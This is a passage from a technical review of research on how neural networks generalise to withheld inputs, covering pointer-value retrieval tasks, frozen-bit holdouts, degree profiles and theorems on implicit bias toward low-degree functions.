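In the test images, these positions contain only the missing digits. The researchers trained two standard image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, using Adam. On matched data, both reached 100 percent accuracy in training and on new images. With the digits withheld, they still reached 100 percent in training, but their accuracy on the test images fell below the 10 percent expected from guessing.

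Zhang and colleagues first take this as a sign that the networks copy labels from similar training examples. Scores below chance need a more specific explanation, which the last column of the table provides. In training, a pointer from 0 to 3 never appears with a label of 1, 2 or 3. A network that follows the pointer correctly but has also learned never to answer 1, 2 or 3 after such a pointer makes no mistakes in training and gets all of those test images wrong. The researchers found signs of this in three test images with a pointer of 0. The network gave the labels 1 to 3 very low scores, whereas a network trained on matched data chose the right label each time. They accept that the failure came from "a true co-occurrences pattern" in the training data.

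They also conclude that the network did not learn the pointer rule, but the test cannot establish this, because a network that had learned the rule together with the exception would get the same score. The exception may even be easier to learn than the rule, because it links the label to the pointer alone, while the rule requires both the pointer and a second digit. If so, a preference for simple functions would contribute to the failure. *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (2022), which introduced another reasoning task, describes the result as a failure under "mild distribution shift". The shift is not mild, because it removes every training example with the right combination of pointer and label.

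Later experiments support the view that the data, not the network's capacity, caused the failure. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with ResNet18, which scored 99.10 percent in training and 0.00 percent on the withheld digits. They then replaced the network's internal activations for one quarter of an image with those from another image, and trained it to give the pointer rule's answer for the recombined digits. Accuracy on the withheld digits rose to 93.93 percent, so this architecture can represent the rule and gradient descent can find it.

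The method also supplies the missing combinations, however, because it can move the activations for a 2 at the bottom left to the top right. When Geiger and colleagues allowed only transfers between matching quarters, accuracy fell to 0.09 percent. Cutting up training images and adding recombined versions to the training data worked almost as well as the full method, reaching 90.90 percent. Training the network to name all four digits as well as give the answer left its score at zero. The successful methods each gave the network evidence against the exception.

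### Later versions of the benchmark

Several later versions make the retrieval longer or harder. In *Adaptivity and Modularity for Efficient Generalization Over Task Complexity* (2023), each selected digit can become the next pointer, and the network has to keep following pointers until it meets a stopping condition. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) adapts that task to chains of words. In *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024), a digit selects a row of images, and the label is usually the parity of a count within that row.

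In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) returned to the question of which rule a network learns. Their images contain a pointer, a left digit and a right digit in coloured ink. A pointer below 5 selects the left digit and any other pointer selects the right one, and the label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more. In training, digits of 5 or more are always reddish and smaller ones greenish, so a rule based on colour gives the same labels as the intended rule based on shape.

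Convolutional networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. The researchers then edited the images one digit at a time, either recolouring the digit or swapping it for one of the other size. The networks' answers differed from the shape rule's on 26 percent of the edits, as often as the colour rule's answers do, and the researchers conclude that the networks had learned the colour rule. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, the error fell to 3 percent as the amount of data grew.

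This design is more informative than the 2021 image test because it specifies both rules in advance, so a wrong answer indicates what the network learned instead. More data of the original kind cannot distinguish the two rules, and Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error. If the rules differ on 26 percent of edits, any function must differ from one of them on at least 13 percent, so no learner that sees only such data can guarantee an error below 13 percent.

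### Missing sequences and discarded runs

Zhang and colleagues obtained a much better result with strings. For a task of complexity m, they removed every training string whose window contained the sequence 0, 1, …, m. In the hardest version, they also removed every string whose window contained a reordering of that sequence. They then tested the networks only on strings with the withheld windows. The networks they kept in the analysis reached 100 percent accuracy.

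This test avoids the misleading correlation in the image version. For example, at m = 2 there are 1,000 possible windows, and the hardest version withholds the six that consist of 0, 1 and 2 in some order. All six have the label 3. Another 94 windows with that label remain in training, so training does not teach the network to rule it out. Copying the label of a window that differs in one digit always gives the wrong answer. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a network has learned something like addition, at least for a small gap in otherwise complete data.

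At m = 3, training was often unstable, and the researchers discarded runs with a training accuracy below 60 percent (20 percent in the experiments with up to 50 million strings). This is reasonable if the question is which interpolator training produces, because these runs had not produced one.

They also excluded "slow learners", which eventually fitted the training data perfectly but did poorly on the test. These exclusions matter more because the slow learners had the same architecture, training method and data as the successful networks, yet fitted that data with different functions. Their internal activations also differed. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, two fast learners scored 0.91, while a fast and a slow learner scored 0.32.

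A tester can see how fast a network trains without looking at its test score, so they could set a rule in advance for excluding slow learners. Zhang and colleagues give neither a speed cut-off nor the number of runs they excluded. Their result shows that SGD can learn the addition rule when some sums are missing, but not how often it does.

### A theorem about noise-sensitive functions

The 2021 experiments suggested that networks find noise-sensitive functions harder to learn. In 2022 Abbe and colleagues proved a version of this for matched training and test data. Their theorem is about noisy gradient descent, which adds a small random change to the weights at every step. If the target function is +1 and −1 equally often, then

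error ≥ 1/2 − (γ × t × √E × A / σ) × S^(1/4)

where S is the noise stability of the target, γ the learning rate, t the number of steps, E the number of connections in the network, A the largest gradient allowed and σ the scale of the noise. An error of 1/2 is no better than guessing.

For the parity of 100 bits and δ = 0.2, S is 0.6^100 and its fourth root is about 0.000003. The expression in brackets would have to reach about 88,000 for the theorem to allow an error of 1/4. For 400 bits it would have to reach about 4 × 10^21, which longer training or a larger network can't realistically achieve.

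The theorem assumes that reordering the input bits does not change the probabilities of the starting weights. Learning the target is then exactly as hard as learning any reordered version of it. If these versions are almost uncorrelated, the gradient is almost the same whichever of them is the target, and the noise hides the small difference.

The theorem also requires input doubling. Abbe and colleagues extend the target's n input bits with n more that do not affect the label. This condition is needed because of the parity of all n bits, which stays the same when the bits are reordered. A designer could therefore build it into the starting weights without breaking the symmetry, and the network would compute it before any training. With the extra bits, the relevant n could be any n of the 2n, and symmetric starting weights cannot favour the right ones.

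Doubling the number of positions from n to 2n also connects the argument to noise. A random reordering of the 2n positions leaves a term of k bits entirely within the original n positions with probability at most 1/2^k. Noise with δ = 1/4 multiplies the same term by exactly 1/2^k. A function with low noise stability must therefore have little correlation with its reordered versions.

Abbe and colleagues can drop the extra bits if the target has almost no weight on terms containing nearly all the bits and its weight is not spread over a huge number of tiny coefficients. The parity of all bits does not meet the first condition. Shoshani and Shamir later covered that case for networks with one hidden layer and normally distributed starting weights.

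The theorem meaningfully limits SGD only when the batch is very large. For the parity of 100 bits among 200, the batch would need about 9 × 10^58 examples. With batches of 64, which Abbe and colleagues used in their main experiments, the bound is too weak to rule out much. The theorem also applies only to learning from inputs and final labels. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that transformers can learn parity efficiently if they work through intermediate steps.

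For a pointer task with p pointer bits and windows that do not overlap, noise stability is

(1 − δ)^p × (the noise stability of the window function)

because a changed pointer selects an unrelated window, which agrees with the original one only by chance. The appendix to the 2022 paper prints a different formula, which counts the chance that noise leaves the window untouched twice. The main conclusion holds under either formula. If the label is a parity, and the width of the window grows faster than the logarithm of the input length, noisy gradient descent cannot learn the task in a reasonable time. The theorem does not exclude majority windows of any width, because their noise stability never falls below a fixed level, but this does not prove that they are easy to learn.

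Having difficulty learning high-degree functions from complete data is also different from preferring low-degree functions when several functions fit. To test for this preference, Abbe and colleagues used a simpler gap in the data than missing digit combinations. They kept one input bit fixed throughout training.

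## Freezing one input bit: predicting the error in advance

In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe and colleagues held one input bit at +1 in training and let it vary at test time. They call this frozen-bit holdout the canonical holdout. With a single frozen bit, it is possible to predict how badly a network will fail, which Zhang and colleagues could not do when they withheld combinations of digits.

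To freeze bit k of an n-bit input, the tester draws training inputs only from the half of all 2^n inputs with xk = +1. The other bits are independent coin flips. In this section, "error" means half the average squared difference between the trained network and the target function over all 2^n inputs.

### Terms that look the same in training

If x2 is always +1 in training, then x2x3 equals x3 on every training input, x1x2x3 equals x1x3, and x2 equals the constant 1. Every term that contains the frozen bit has the same value as the term with that bit removed, so the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients. If the coefficients of x3 and x2x3 must add up to 1/2, the network can fit the data with 1/2 and 0, 0 and 1/2, 1/4 each, or 5 and −4.5.

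Abbe and colleagues hypothesise that MLPs and transformers trained by gradient descent learn the shorter of the twin terms first. Once the shorter term accounts for the labels, little error remains to increase the longer term's coefficient. The network should therefore end up close to the target function with +1 substituted for xk, and its output should not depend on xk.

### From the hypothesis to a number

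The Boolean influence of bit k on a function with values +1 and −1 is the probability that flipping bit k of a random input changes the output. It equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that contain xk, which also defines influence for functions with other values. In the majority of three bits, x1 occurs in two terms, with coefficients 1/2 and −1/2, so its influence is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The first definition gives the same value, because flipping x1 changes the majority exactly when the other two bits disagree, which happens half the time.

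The hypothesis leads to the influence in a few steps. Write the target as

f = A + xk × B

where A and B do not depend on xk. In training xk is +1, so the labels are A + B, and under the hypothesis the network computes A + B on every input. The difference between the target and the network is

f − (A + B) = (xk − 1) × B

which is 0 when xk = +1 and −2B when xk = −1. The squared difference is therefore 4B² on half of the inputs and zero on the rest, with an average of 2 × (the average of B²). Half of that is the average of B², which equals the sum of the squared coefficients in B. Those are the coefficients of the terms that contain xk, so

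error = influence of bit k

If the outputs are +1 and −1, this number is the share of the withheld inputs that the network gets wrong.

The formula does not include the network's size, the learning rate or the length of training, so a tester can predict the error before training anything. This makes the hypothesis much easier to refute than a general claim that networks prefer simple functions. The calculation requires the target function, because nobody could estimate the influence of bit k from training data in which that bit never changes.

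### A pointer task with four bits

Abbe and colleagues illustrate the formula with a small pointer task. The pointer is x1. If it is +1, the label is the product of x2 and x3, and if it is −1, the label is the product of x3 and x4:

f = (1 + x1)/2 × x2x3 + (1 − x1)/2 × x3x4

Multiplied out, this is

f = (x2x3 + x3x4 + x1x2x3 − x1x3x4)/2

Now freeze x2 at +1. The first and third terms have shorter twins, x3 and x1x3, so under the hypothesis the network learns

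(x3 + x3x4 + x1x3 − x1x3x4)/2

This function equals x3 when the pointer is +1 and x3x4 when it is −1. Two terms of the target contain x2, each with coefficient 1/2, so the influence of x2 is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Counting cases gives the same result. The learned function is wrong on four of the sixteen inputs, those with x1 = +1 and x2 = −1. Its squared error is 4 on each of them, so the average over all inputs is 1 and the error, which is half that average, is 1/2.

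Other interpolators could also be called simple, such as the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Two numbers that must add up to 1/2 have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal, so this function gives 1/4 to x3 and 1/4 to x2x3, and divides every other pair equally too. Its output is therefore zero on the eight withheld inputs, where x2 = −1. The squared error on each of these is 1, so the average over all inputs is 1/2 and the error is 1/4, half that of the low-degree function. (The paper's general formula for the interpolators mislabels this case as the low-degree one, but its formulas for the two functions are correct.) The function gives no answer on the withheld inputs, but squared error penalises a zero less than a wrong sign, so the lower error does not mean that this function is closer to the pointer rule.

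A preference for short descriptions may favour a different function from a preference for low degree. The target applies one operation, multiplying two neighbouring bits, and the pointer only determines which two. The low-degree function needs two operations, copying x3 in one case and multiplying x3 by x4 in the other. Abbe and colleagues suggest that the target may therefore have the shorter description, in which case a learner that preferred short descriptions could recover it and make no errors. A tester can tell from the coefficients which of the two functions a network has learned.

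The error alone is a less certain guide. Suppose a network gives a share p of each learned coefficient to the longer twin and the rest to the shorter one. For a target with values +1 and −1, the error is then

(1 − p)² × influence + p² × (1 − influence)

When p = 0, the error equals the influence, and when p = 1/2, it is 1/4 whatever the influence is. But the error also equals the influence when p is twice the influence. For example, if the influence is 3/16, a network that gives 3/8 of every coefficient to the longer terms has the same error as one that gives them none. A match between error and influence on a single bit is therefore weak evidence that p = 0. Matches across bits with different influences, along with a direct check of the coefficients, would be better evidence.

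### Eleven bits and a majority vote

In their main experiment, Abbe and colleagues used three pointer bits and eight data bits, numbered 4 to 11. The pointer selects the start of a three-bit window, and the label is the majority of the bits in that window. The last two windows are cut short by the end of the string and contain two bits and one bit. A tie in the two-bit window gives the label 0.

The researchers froze each data bit in turn but never a pointer bit. They trained an MLP, a transformer and an MLP-Mixer on each version with SGD, repeated every run 40 times and averaged the errors. They used many training examples so that the networks would learn the frozen function before the test.

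The bits have different influences because some occur in more windows than others. Bit 4 occurs only in the first window, which the pointer selects one time in eight, and flipping it there changes the majority half the time, so its influence is 1/16. The definition gives these values for all the data bits:

| Frozen bit | Windows that contain it | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.125 |
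| 6, 7, 8 or 9 | 3 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 3, one of them cut short | 0.156 |
| 11 | 3, two of them cut short | 0.219 |

The errors of the MLP and the transformer stayed close to the influence of whichever bit was frozen. This rules out the interpolator with the smallest coefficients, which would have had an error of about 0.234 for every bit. The MLP-Mixer's errors rose and fell with the influence but were offset from it.

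The coefficients explain the difference. The target contains 0.1875 × x6 and no constant term, so when x6 is frozen, a network can learn the constant 0.1875 instead. The MLP and the transformer first learned the terms that do not contain x6 and relied on them almost entirely. The MLP-Mixer learned the constant and x6 to about the same extent.

The training data contained the information needed for a better answer. With x6 frozen, three windows never have a −1 in one of their positions, but the other three full windows include every combination of three bits. A network that had learned one majority rule and applied it to every window would have made no errors. Abbe and colleagues deliberately kept this feature of the original benchmark to see whether networks would apply a shared rule in this way. The MLP and the transformer did not, at least for the windows with the frozen bit.

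### Other window rules and other targets

In further experiments, the last windows wrapped around to the first data bit, so every data bit had the same influence. With p pointer bits, this influence is the sum of the influences of all the positions in the window, divided by 2^p. For the parity of a w-bit window, it is w/2^p, because every flip changes the parity. For the minimum, it is w/2^(p + w − 1), because a flip changes the minimum only if all the other bits in the window are +1. Widening the window from two bits to four therefore doubles the predicted error for parity but halves it for the minimum.

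Abbe and colleagues trained these networks with Adam. With three pointer bits, the errors of all three architectures closely followed the influence as the width of the majority and parity windows changed, even for the MLP-Mixer, which had shown an offset in the main experiment. The researchers had changed both the optimiser and the treatment of the last windows, so it is unclear which change closed the gap. Parity was hard to learn even on the kind of inputs used in training, where the MLP and the MLP-Mixer still had errors between 0.05 and 0.10 with four-bit windows.

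The offset also appeared in a larger task with four pointer bits and sixteen data bits. The table gives errors averaged over 20 runs. The last column gives the error, calculated from the definition, of the interpolator with the smallest coefficients.

| Window rule | Influence | MLP | Transformer | MLP-Mixer | Smallest coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 2 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.118 | 0.250 |
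| Parity of 3 | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.198 | 0.329 | 0.250 |
| Majority of 3 | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.194 | 0.250 |
| Majority of 4 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.094 | 0.156 |

The errors of the MLP and the transformer are within about 10 percent of the prediction in every row. The MLP's error on parity exceeds the influence by 0.018, which is more than the 95 percent margin of 0.004, so the match is not exact. The MLP-Mixer's errors are 1.75 to 2.1 times the influence. On parity, its error is higher than that of the interpolator with the smallest coefficients, so it may have relied more on the longer terms than on the shorter ones, or may not have learned the training data completely.

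Two targets without pointers gave a more mixed result. The first was a sum of products of neighbouring bits,

x1x2 + 2x2x3 + 3x3x4 + … + 10x10x11

and the MLP and the transformer again had errors close to the influence, while the MLP-Mixer had an offset. The second was a "staircase" of fourteen terms, each of which adds one bit to the one before:

x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + … + x1x2x3…x14

Here only the MLP's error stayed close to the influence. The transformer's error was now offset too, and its coefficients with x8 frozen showed a weaker preference for the shorter terms. Abbe and colleagues point out that pointer tasks are symmetric across windows, whereas these two targets are not. The missing symmetry cannot be the whole explanation, because the sum of products also lacks it, and there the transformer's errors matched the influence. The preference evidently varies with the target as well as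 the architecture.

These targets also show why a low error does not indicate a stronger preference for low degree. For both, if a network fits the training data and gives a small enough share of each coefficient to the longer terms, its error is below the influence. A larger share can raise the error above the influence. With x14 frozen in the staircase, for example, the influence is 1, and the error is below 1 for any share under a quarter and above 1 for any share over a quarter. In the majority tasks, by contrast, the MLP-Mixer's weaker preference went with a higher error.

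### Linear regression divides the constant equally

Abbe and colleagues also proved a theorem for linear regression, where the model is a weighted sum of the bits plus a constant. Suppose the target is linear too, with constant c0 and a coefficient ck for the frozen bit. During training xk always equals 1, so its weight does exactly the same job as the model's constant. Gradient descent changes both by the same amount at every step. Their sum converges to c0 + ck, the average label in training, and their difference never changes. If both start at zero, each ends at half the sum, as the two weights did in the earlier example with input (1, 1) and label 2. The error is then

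(c0 − ck)² / 4

If the weight and the constant start at independent random values with the same mean and each with variance σ², the expected error is higher by σ²/2.

If the average label in training is zero, then c0 = −ck and the formula reduces to ck², the influence of the frozen bit. Abbe and colleagues present this as a proof of their hypothesis for a simple model, but it is weak support. When the sum c0 + ck is zero, linear regression has nothing to divide between the constant and xk, so the low-degree function is also the one with the smallest coefficients. When the sum is not zero, the two functions differ, and linear regression, which has no preference for the shorter term, learns the one with the smallest coefficients.

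The researchers' test function for linear models makes the gap visible:

1 + 2x1 − 3x2 + 4x3 − … − 11x10 + 12x11

| Frozen bit | Average label in training | Error of linear regression | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 | 0.25 | 4 |
| x2 | −2 | 4 | 9 |
| x10 | −10 | 36 | 121 |
| x11 | 13 | 30.25 | 144 |

Abbe and colleagues also trained linear networks with several layers on this function, with 256 units in each hidden layer. As they added layers, the errors moved from the regression values towards the influence. In a network with three layers, the errors also approached the influence as they made the starting weights smaller. The limit on those weights ranged from 1/16 to about one millionth in the layers with 256 inputs.

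They give an informal reason for each effect. A linear network with L layers has a list of constants in every layer. These L lists and the weights on the frozen bit can all contribute to the constant in the network's output. If all L + 1 parts contributed equally, a network with three layers would assign a quarter of the constant to x1 when x1 is frozen, rather than half. The error would be (2 − 3/4)² = 1.56, compared with 0.25 for regression and 4 for a network that ignores x1.

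The size of the starting weights matters because the gradient for an early layer is multiplied by the weights of all later layers. If those weights are tiny, the first steps hardly change the early layers, while the constant in the last layer, whose gradient is not scaled down, fits most of the average label. The weights on the frozen bit are in the first layer, so they receive the smallest updates. In 2024 Abbe and colleagues proved versions of this argument for two kinds of linear network. In these models gradient descent produces the preference for the shorter term only when the network has additional layers, and the preference becomes stronger as the starting weights shrink.

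The agreement between error and influence applies to the end of training. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, studied the earlier stages in a diagonal linear network, where each input bit has its own chain of weights. At first the network is wrong about many bits, and the frozen bit accounts for only a small part of the total error. While no single bit dominates the error, the error over all inputs is at most a constant multiple of the training error. Later the network learns the other bits and the training error goes to zero, but the mistake about the frozen bit remains. Stopping early would make the training error a better guide to the total error only by leaving larger errors on the other bits, and would not remove the mistake about the frozen bit.

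### Larger gaps and other inputs

Freezing a bit is one of the simplest ways to withhold a region of inputs. Each term containing xk can be replaced by the same term without xk, so the tester can write down the low-degree function by setting xk to 1. If the training data lack only the inputs with x1 = x2 = −1, both bits still vary and neither can simply be dropped from the formula. The influence of a single bit then no longer gives the error, and finding the low-degree function takes more algebra.

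The networks also received the bits directly, whereas the original benchmark included a version with images of handwritten digits. Abbe and colleagues leave open how networks would behave on such images, since a network that must also recognise the digits might learn the terms in a different order. The coding of the inputs can matter even without images. According to *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024), networks that receive digits as plain integers may not learn the function of lowest degree.

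They also left open how to reverse the preference when it leads to wrong answers. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) found that standard transformers still tend towards the low-degree rule on related tasks, and that an attention mask designed for the particular task can make them learn the intended rule.

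## Generalization on the Unseen: the test and the theorems

The frozen-bit formula predicts the error for only one kind of gap in the training data. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues introduced a test that covers any gap, and they extended the work in 2024. They also proved that, for three simple kinds of model, the trained model approaches the interpolator of lowest degree, where degree is defined precisely enough to pick out a single function.

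### The test

In Generalization on the Unseen (GOTU), the tester chooses a target function and an unseen domain U. The network trains on every input outside U until it fits them all, and the tester then scores it only inside U:

GOTU error = average over all x in U of (network(x) − target(x))²

Learning theory usually attributes errors to a model that cannot represent the target, a training sample that is too small, or training that stops at a poor solution. In GOTU the network is large enough to fit the data and sees everything outside U, which rules out the first two causes. Its outputs inside U depend only on its implicit bias, although they can still vary with the random starting weights.

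The main theorem concerns sparse targets, which depend on P of the input's d bits. The unseen domain consists of all inputs in which those P bits take certain combinations of values, whatever the other bits are.

The algebra of the two-bit case works for any unseen domain. The training inputs are those that satisfy one or more equations, such as (1 − x1)(1 − x2) = 0 if x1 and x2 are never both −1, or x1 − 1 = 0 if x1 is frozen at +1. Adding multiples of the left-hand sides to the target changes no training label, and every interpolator of the target can be written this way.

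### Comparing functions degree by degree

Choosing the lowest degree often leaves several candidates. Suppose x1 is frozen at +1 in the training data and the target is x1x2 + x1x3x4. The functions x1x2 + x3x4 and x2 + x3x4 both fit that data and have degree 2, but in the first, x1x2 could be replaced by the shorter term x2.

Abbe and colleagues therefore compare degree profiles. A function's degree profile lists the sum of its squared coefficients at each degree, from the highest degree down. The three-bit majority has the profile (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0) for degrees 3, 2, 1 and 0. The smaller of two profiles is the one with the smaller number at the highest degree where they differ. On four bits, x1x2 + x3x4 has the profile (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) and x2 + x3x4 has (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), so the second is smaller. The minimum-degree interpolator is the interpolator with the smallest profile.

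There is only one. Suppose two different interpolators shared the smallest profile. Their average would also fit the training data, since both give the right label on every training input. If a term has coefficient a in one function and b in the other, its squared coefficient in the average is

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − ((a − b)/2)²

When we add this up over all terms of one degree, the first part gives the number that the two profiles share, and the second part reduces that number whenever the functions differ at that degree. The average would then have a smaller profile than either function, which is a contradiction.

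Within a single degree, this comparison favours small coefficients. If x1 and x2 are always equal in training and the target is x1 + x2, the function 2x1 also fits the data and has degree 1. Its squared coefficients add up to 4, compared with 2 for the target, so the target is the minimum-degree interpolator. Across degrees, even the smallest reduction in this sum at a high degree outweighs any increase at lower degrees.

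### Three voters

In the main example, the target is the majority vote of three voters, and voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. Since (1 − x1)(1 − x2) = 0 there, x1x2 equals x1 + x2 − 1, and so x1x2x3 equals x1x3 + x2x3 − x3. Substituting this into (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2 gives

(x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3)/2

which agrees with the majority on all six training inputs but has degree 2 instead of 3. It is not the only interpolator of degree 2. Adding a(1 − x1)(1 − x2) gives another one for every number a, but it also adds the term ax1x2, which makes the profile larger unless a = 0.

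The table compares this function with the majority and with the interpolator that has the smallest coefficients overall. The middle columns give the squared coefficients at each degree, and the last two give the outputs on the withheld inputs.

| Function | Degree 3 | Degree 2 | Degree 1 | Constant | (−1, −1, +1) | (−1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
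| Minimum degree | 0 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| Smallest coefficients | 1/4 | 1/16 | 3/8 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |

The minimum-degree interpolator is off by 2 on both withheld inputs, so its GOTU error is 4. The error comes from treating voter 3 differently from the others. When x3 = +1, the formula always gives +1, which is correct throughout the training data because at least one of the other two voters also votes +1. When x3 = −1, the formula reduces to x1 + x2 − 1, the same function as in the two-bit case.

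This function would score 50 percent on the withheld inputs if only the sign were checked. Ma and colleagues found that standard transformers averaged about 60 percent on unseen majority inputs, although results varied widely between runs.

The training data contain a clue to the right answer. Reversing all three votes reverses the majority and turns both withheld inputs into training inputs with the label +1. A learner that assumed this symmetry would therefore answer −1 both times. Abbe and colleagues cite such symmetries as a reason to hope that some learners could succeed on an unseen domain. The minimum-degree interpolator lacks this symmetry, so a preference for low degree is a disadvantage here.

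### Why random features favour low degree

The first theorem is about the random features model, which computes

output = (1/√N) × sum over i of ai × s(wi · x + bi)

Here N is the number of features, s is the activation and wi · x is a weighted sum of the input bits. The random weights wi and constants bi come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the output weights ai start at zero.

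Each feature s(wi · x + bi) is a function of the bits, so it has a Fourier-Walsh expansion, in which high-degree terms have small coefficients. For example, if the activation is s(z) = (1 + z)², a feature with weights w1, w2, … and constant b has coefficient 2(1 + b)w1 on x1 and 2w1w2 on x1x2. Averaged over the random weights, the square of the first coefficient is about 4/d and the square of the second is 4/d².

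Something similar holds for other activations. The squared coefficients of a feature add up to its average squared output, which stays bounded as the input gets longer. No bit position is special, so all terms with k bits get equal shares of this total on average. A hundred bits form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so a single triple's average share is at most 1/161,700. In general, for an input of d bits, the average share of a k-bit term is at most of the order of 1/d^k.

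A weak term needs large output weights. The cheapest way to give the output a coefficient c on some term is to make each output weight proportional to that term's coefficient in the corresponding feature. The squared output weights then add up to c²/m, where m is the term's average squared coefficient in the features. With many features, different terms do not interfere with one another, because their coefficients are uncorrelated. The cost of a whole function, meaning the smallest possible sum of squared output weights, is therefore

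cost = sum over all terms T of c(T)² / m(T)

and a term with k bits costs at least of the order of d^k per unit of squared coefficient.

Because the model is linear in its output weights, gradient descent from zero ends at the interpolator with the smallest weight norm. This interpolator uses none of the irrelevant bits, because averaging over those bits removes every term that contains them and lowers the norm, and the resulting function still fits the data. As d grows, the highest-degree terms require far larger weights than the rest. Minimising the norm therefore means minimising the squared coefficients at the highest degree first, then those at the next degree, and so on, which is how degree profiles are compared.

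The two-bit case shows how quickly this happens. With (−1, −1) withheld, every interpolator of x1x2 that uses only these two bits has the form

L × x1x2 + (1 − L) × (x1 + x2 − 1)

where L is the leakage, the share of the replaceable high-degree term that the model keeps. With the activation (1 + z)² and a very large number of features, minimising the cost gives a leakage of about 11 percent for inputs of 15 bits, 2 percent for 100 bits and 0.2 percent for 1,000 bits. On short inputs, then, the theorem's own model keeps some of the product.

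Under the theorem's conditions, the learned function approaches the minimum-degree interpolator on every input with high probability. The number P of relevant bits must stay fixed while the input length d grows, and the number of features must go to infinity before d does. The activation must be continuous, must not grow too fast, and must express every degree up to P about as strongly as the 1/d^k limit allows. The function (1 + z)^k meets this last condition for degrees up to k.

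Some activations fail the last condition. With s(z) = z², the coefficient of x1 in a feature is 2bw1 and that of x1x2 is 2w1w2. Both have an average square of 4/d², so the model does not favour x1 over x1x2. If x2 is frozen and the target is x1x2, the model divides the coefficient equally between x1 and x1x2.

ReLU is a partial failure. It expresses terms of degree 3, 5, 7 and so on unusually weakly, about as weakly as terms with one more bit. A model with ReLU features still replaces terms of degree 2 with terms of degree 1, and terms of degree 3 with terms of degree 2, but it may not replace terms of degree 4 with terms of degree 3. Abbe and colleagues tested this with the target

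x1x2x3 + x1x4x5x6

and x1 frozen at +1, so that the minimum-degree interpolator is x2x3 + x4x5x6. With the activation (1 + z)^6, the model learned that function. With ReLU it replaced x1x2x3 with x2x3, but gave x4x5x6 and x1x4x5x6 equal coefficients. The voting example is safe, because it only requires replacing a term of degree 3 with terms of lower degree.

In this proof, gradient descent accounts only for the preference for small output weights. The ranking by degree comes from the random features, which exist before training starts.

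The theorem also depends on the inputs being bits. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* gives an example in which the target is the constant 1 and the first input is always 1 in training. If the inputs are bits, a model with the activation (1 + z)² learns the constant as d grows. If the other inputs take three or more real values, the same model approaches 0.4x1 + 0.6, which has degree 1. The preference for the lowest degree returns if the random weights are extremely small, or if the input values are evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, of which +1 and −1 are the simplest case.

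### Linear networks

In a linear network, the only possible simplification is to replace a single bit with a constant, so the theorems for these networks are about the frozen bit. They cover two network designs and assume gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The first is the diagonal linear network, which gives each bit its own chain of L weights and has a single constant b:

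output = b + sum over i of (the product of the L weights in chain i) × xi

For any tolerance ε, if L is at least 2 and the starting weights are small enough, the network fits its training data and ends with a coefficient below ε on the frozen bit. The proof makes the informal argument about small starting weights precise. The constant b approaches the average training label exponentially fast, while the frozen bit's chain hardly moves at first. By the time the chain's contribution could matter, b is already close to the average label. The gap that remains keeps shrinking and never changes sign, which limits how much further the chain can move.

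The proof gives an explicit upper limit on the size of the starting weights. Suppose the average training label is 3 and the tolerance is 0.1. With three layers, starting weights of up to about 0.04 are small enough. With two layers, the stated limit is about 10^−11, but this is far stricter than necessary. While b rises from 0 to 3, the product of the two weights can grow to at most about e^6 (roughly 400) times the square of the largest starting weight, so starting weights of 0.016 would keep the product near or below 0.1.

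The second design is a fully connected linear network with two layers. In training, the weights on a frozen bit receive the same updates as the constants in the first layer, so the proof only needs to show that those constants contribute almost nothing. It follows training through three phases. First, the constant in the last layer fits the average label while all other parameters stay small. Next, the weights fit the rest of the target while the first-layer constants remain small. In the last phase, the loss falls exponentially, so no parameter moves far.

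This theorem requires the sum of the squared starting weights in the output layer to exceed the sum for the first layer, which also includes half the squares of that layer's combined constants. Ordinary starting weights do not meet this condition. In a network with 256 hidden units and the default settings of PyTorch, the library used in the experiments, the first layer's sum is about 256 times the output layer's. The proof needs the condition only in its second phase, so the result may well hold without it.

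Abbe and colleagues conjecture that fully connected linear networks of any depth behave in the same way as their starting weights shrink to zero. The first phase of the proof carries over to deeper networks, and so does the third if training reaches the point where that phase begins, but the second phase is an obstacle. As evidence for the conjecture, they trained a network with four layers of 256 units on all 8,192 inputs of thirteen bits, with a linear target whose constant was 1. As they reduced the starting weights, the first three layers' contributions to the learned function's constant went to zero, and the last layer's constant supplied all of it. The conjecture still appears to be open in late 2026.

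### Four times the influence

For these linear networks, the GOTU error with bit k frozen is close to

4 × influence of bit k

whereas the frozen-bit formula gives an error equal to the influence. The two results describe the same learned function and differ only in how they measure error. The frozen-bit formula uses half the squared difference, averaged over all inputs. GOTU uses the full squared difference, averaged only over the withheld half, where all the errors are. Each change doubles the number.

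For example, x1 has an influence of 1/2 in the three-bit majority function. When x1 is frozen in training, the minimum-degree interpolator gets two of the four withheld inputs wrong, with a squared difference of 4 on each of those two. The squared difference averages 2 over the withheld inputs, four times the influence. Half the squared difference, averaged over all eight inputs, is 1/2, which equals the influence.

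### No theorem for transformers

None of these theorems covers a transformer trained by SGD. Abbe and colleagues support their claim about transformers with experiments alone.

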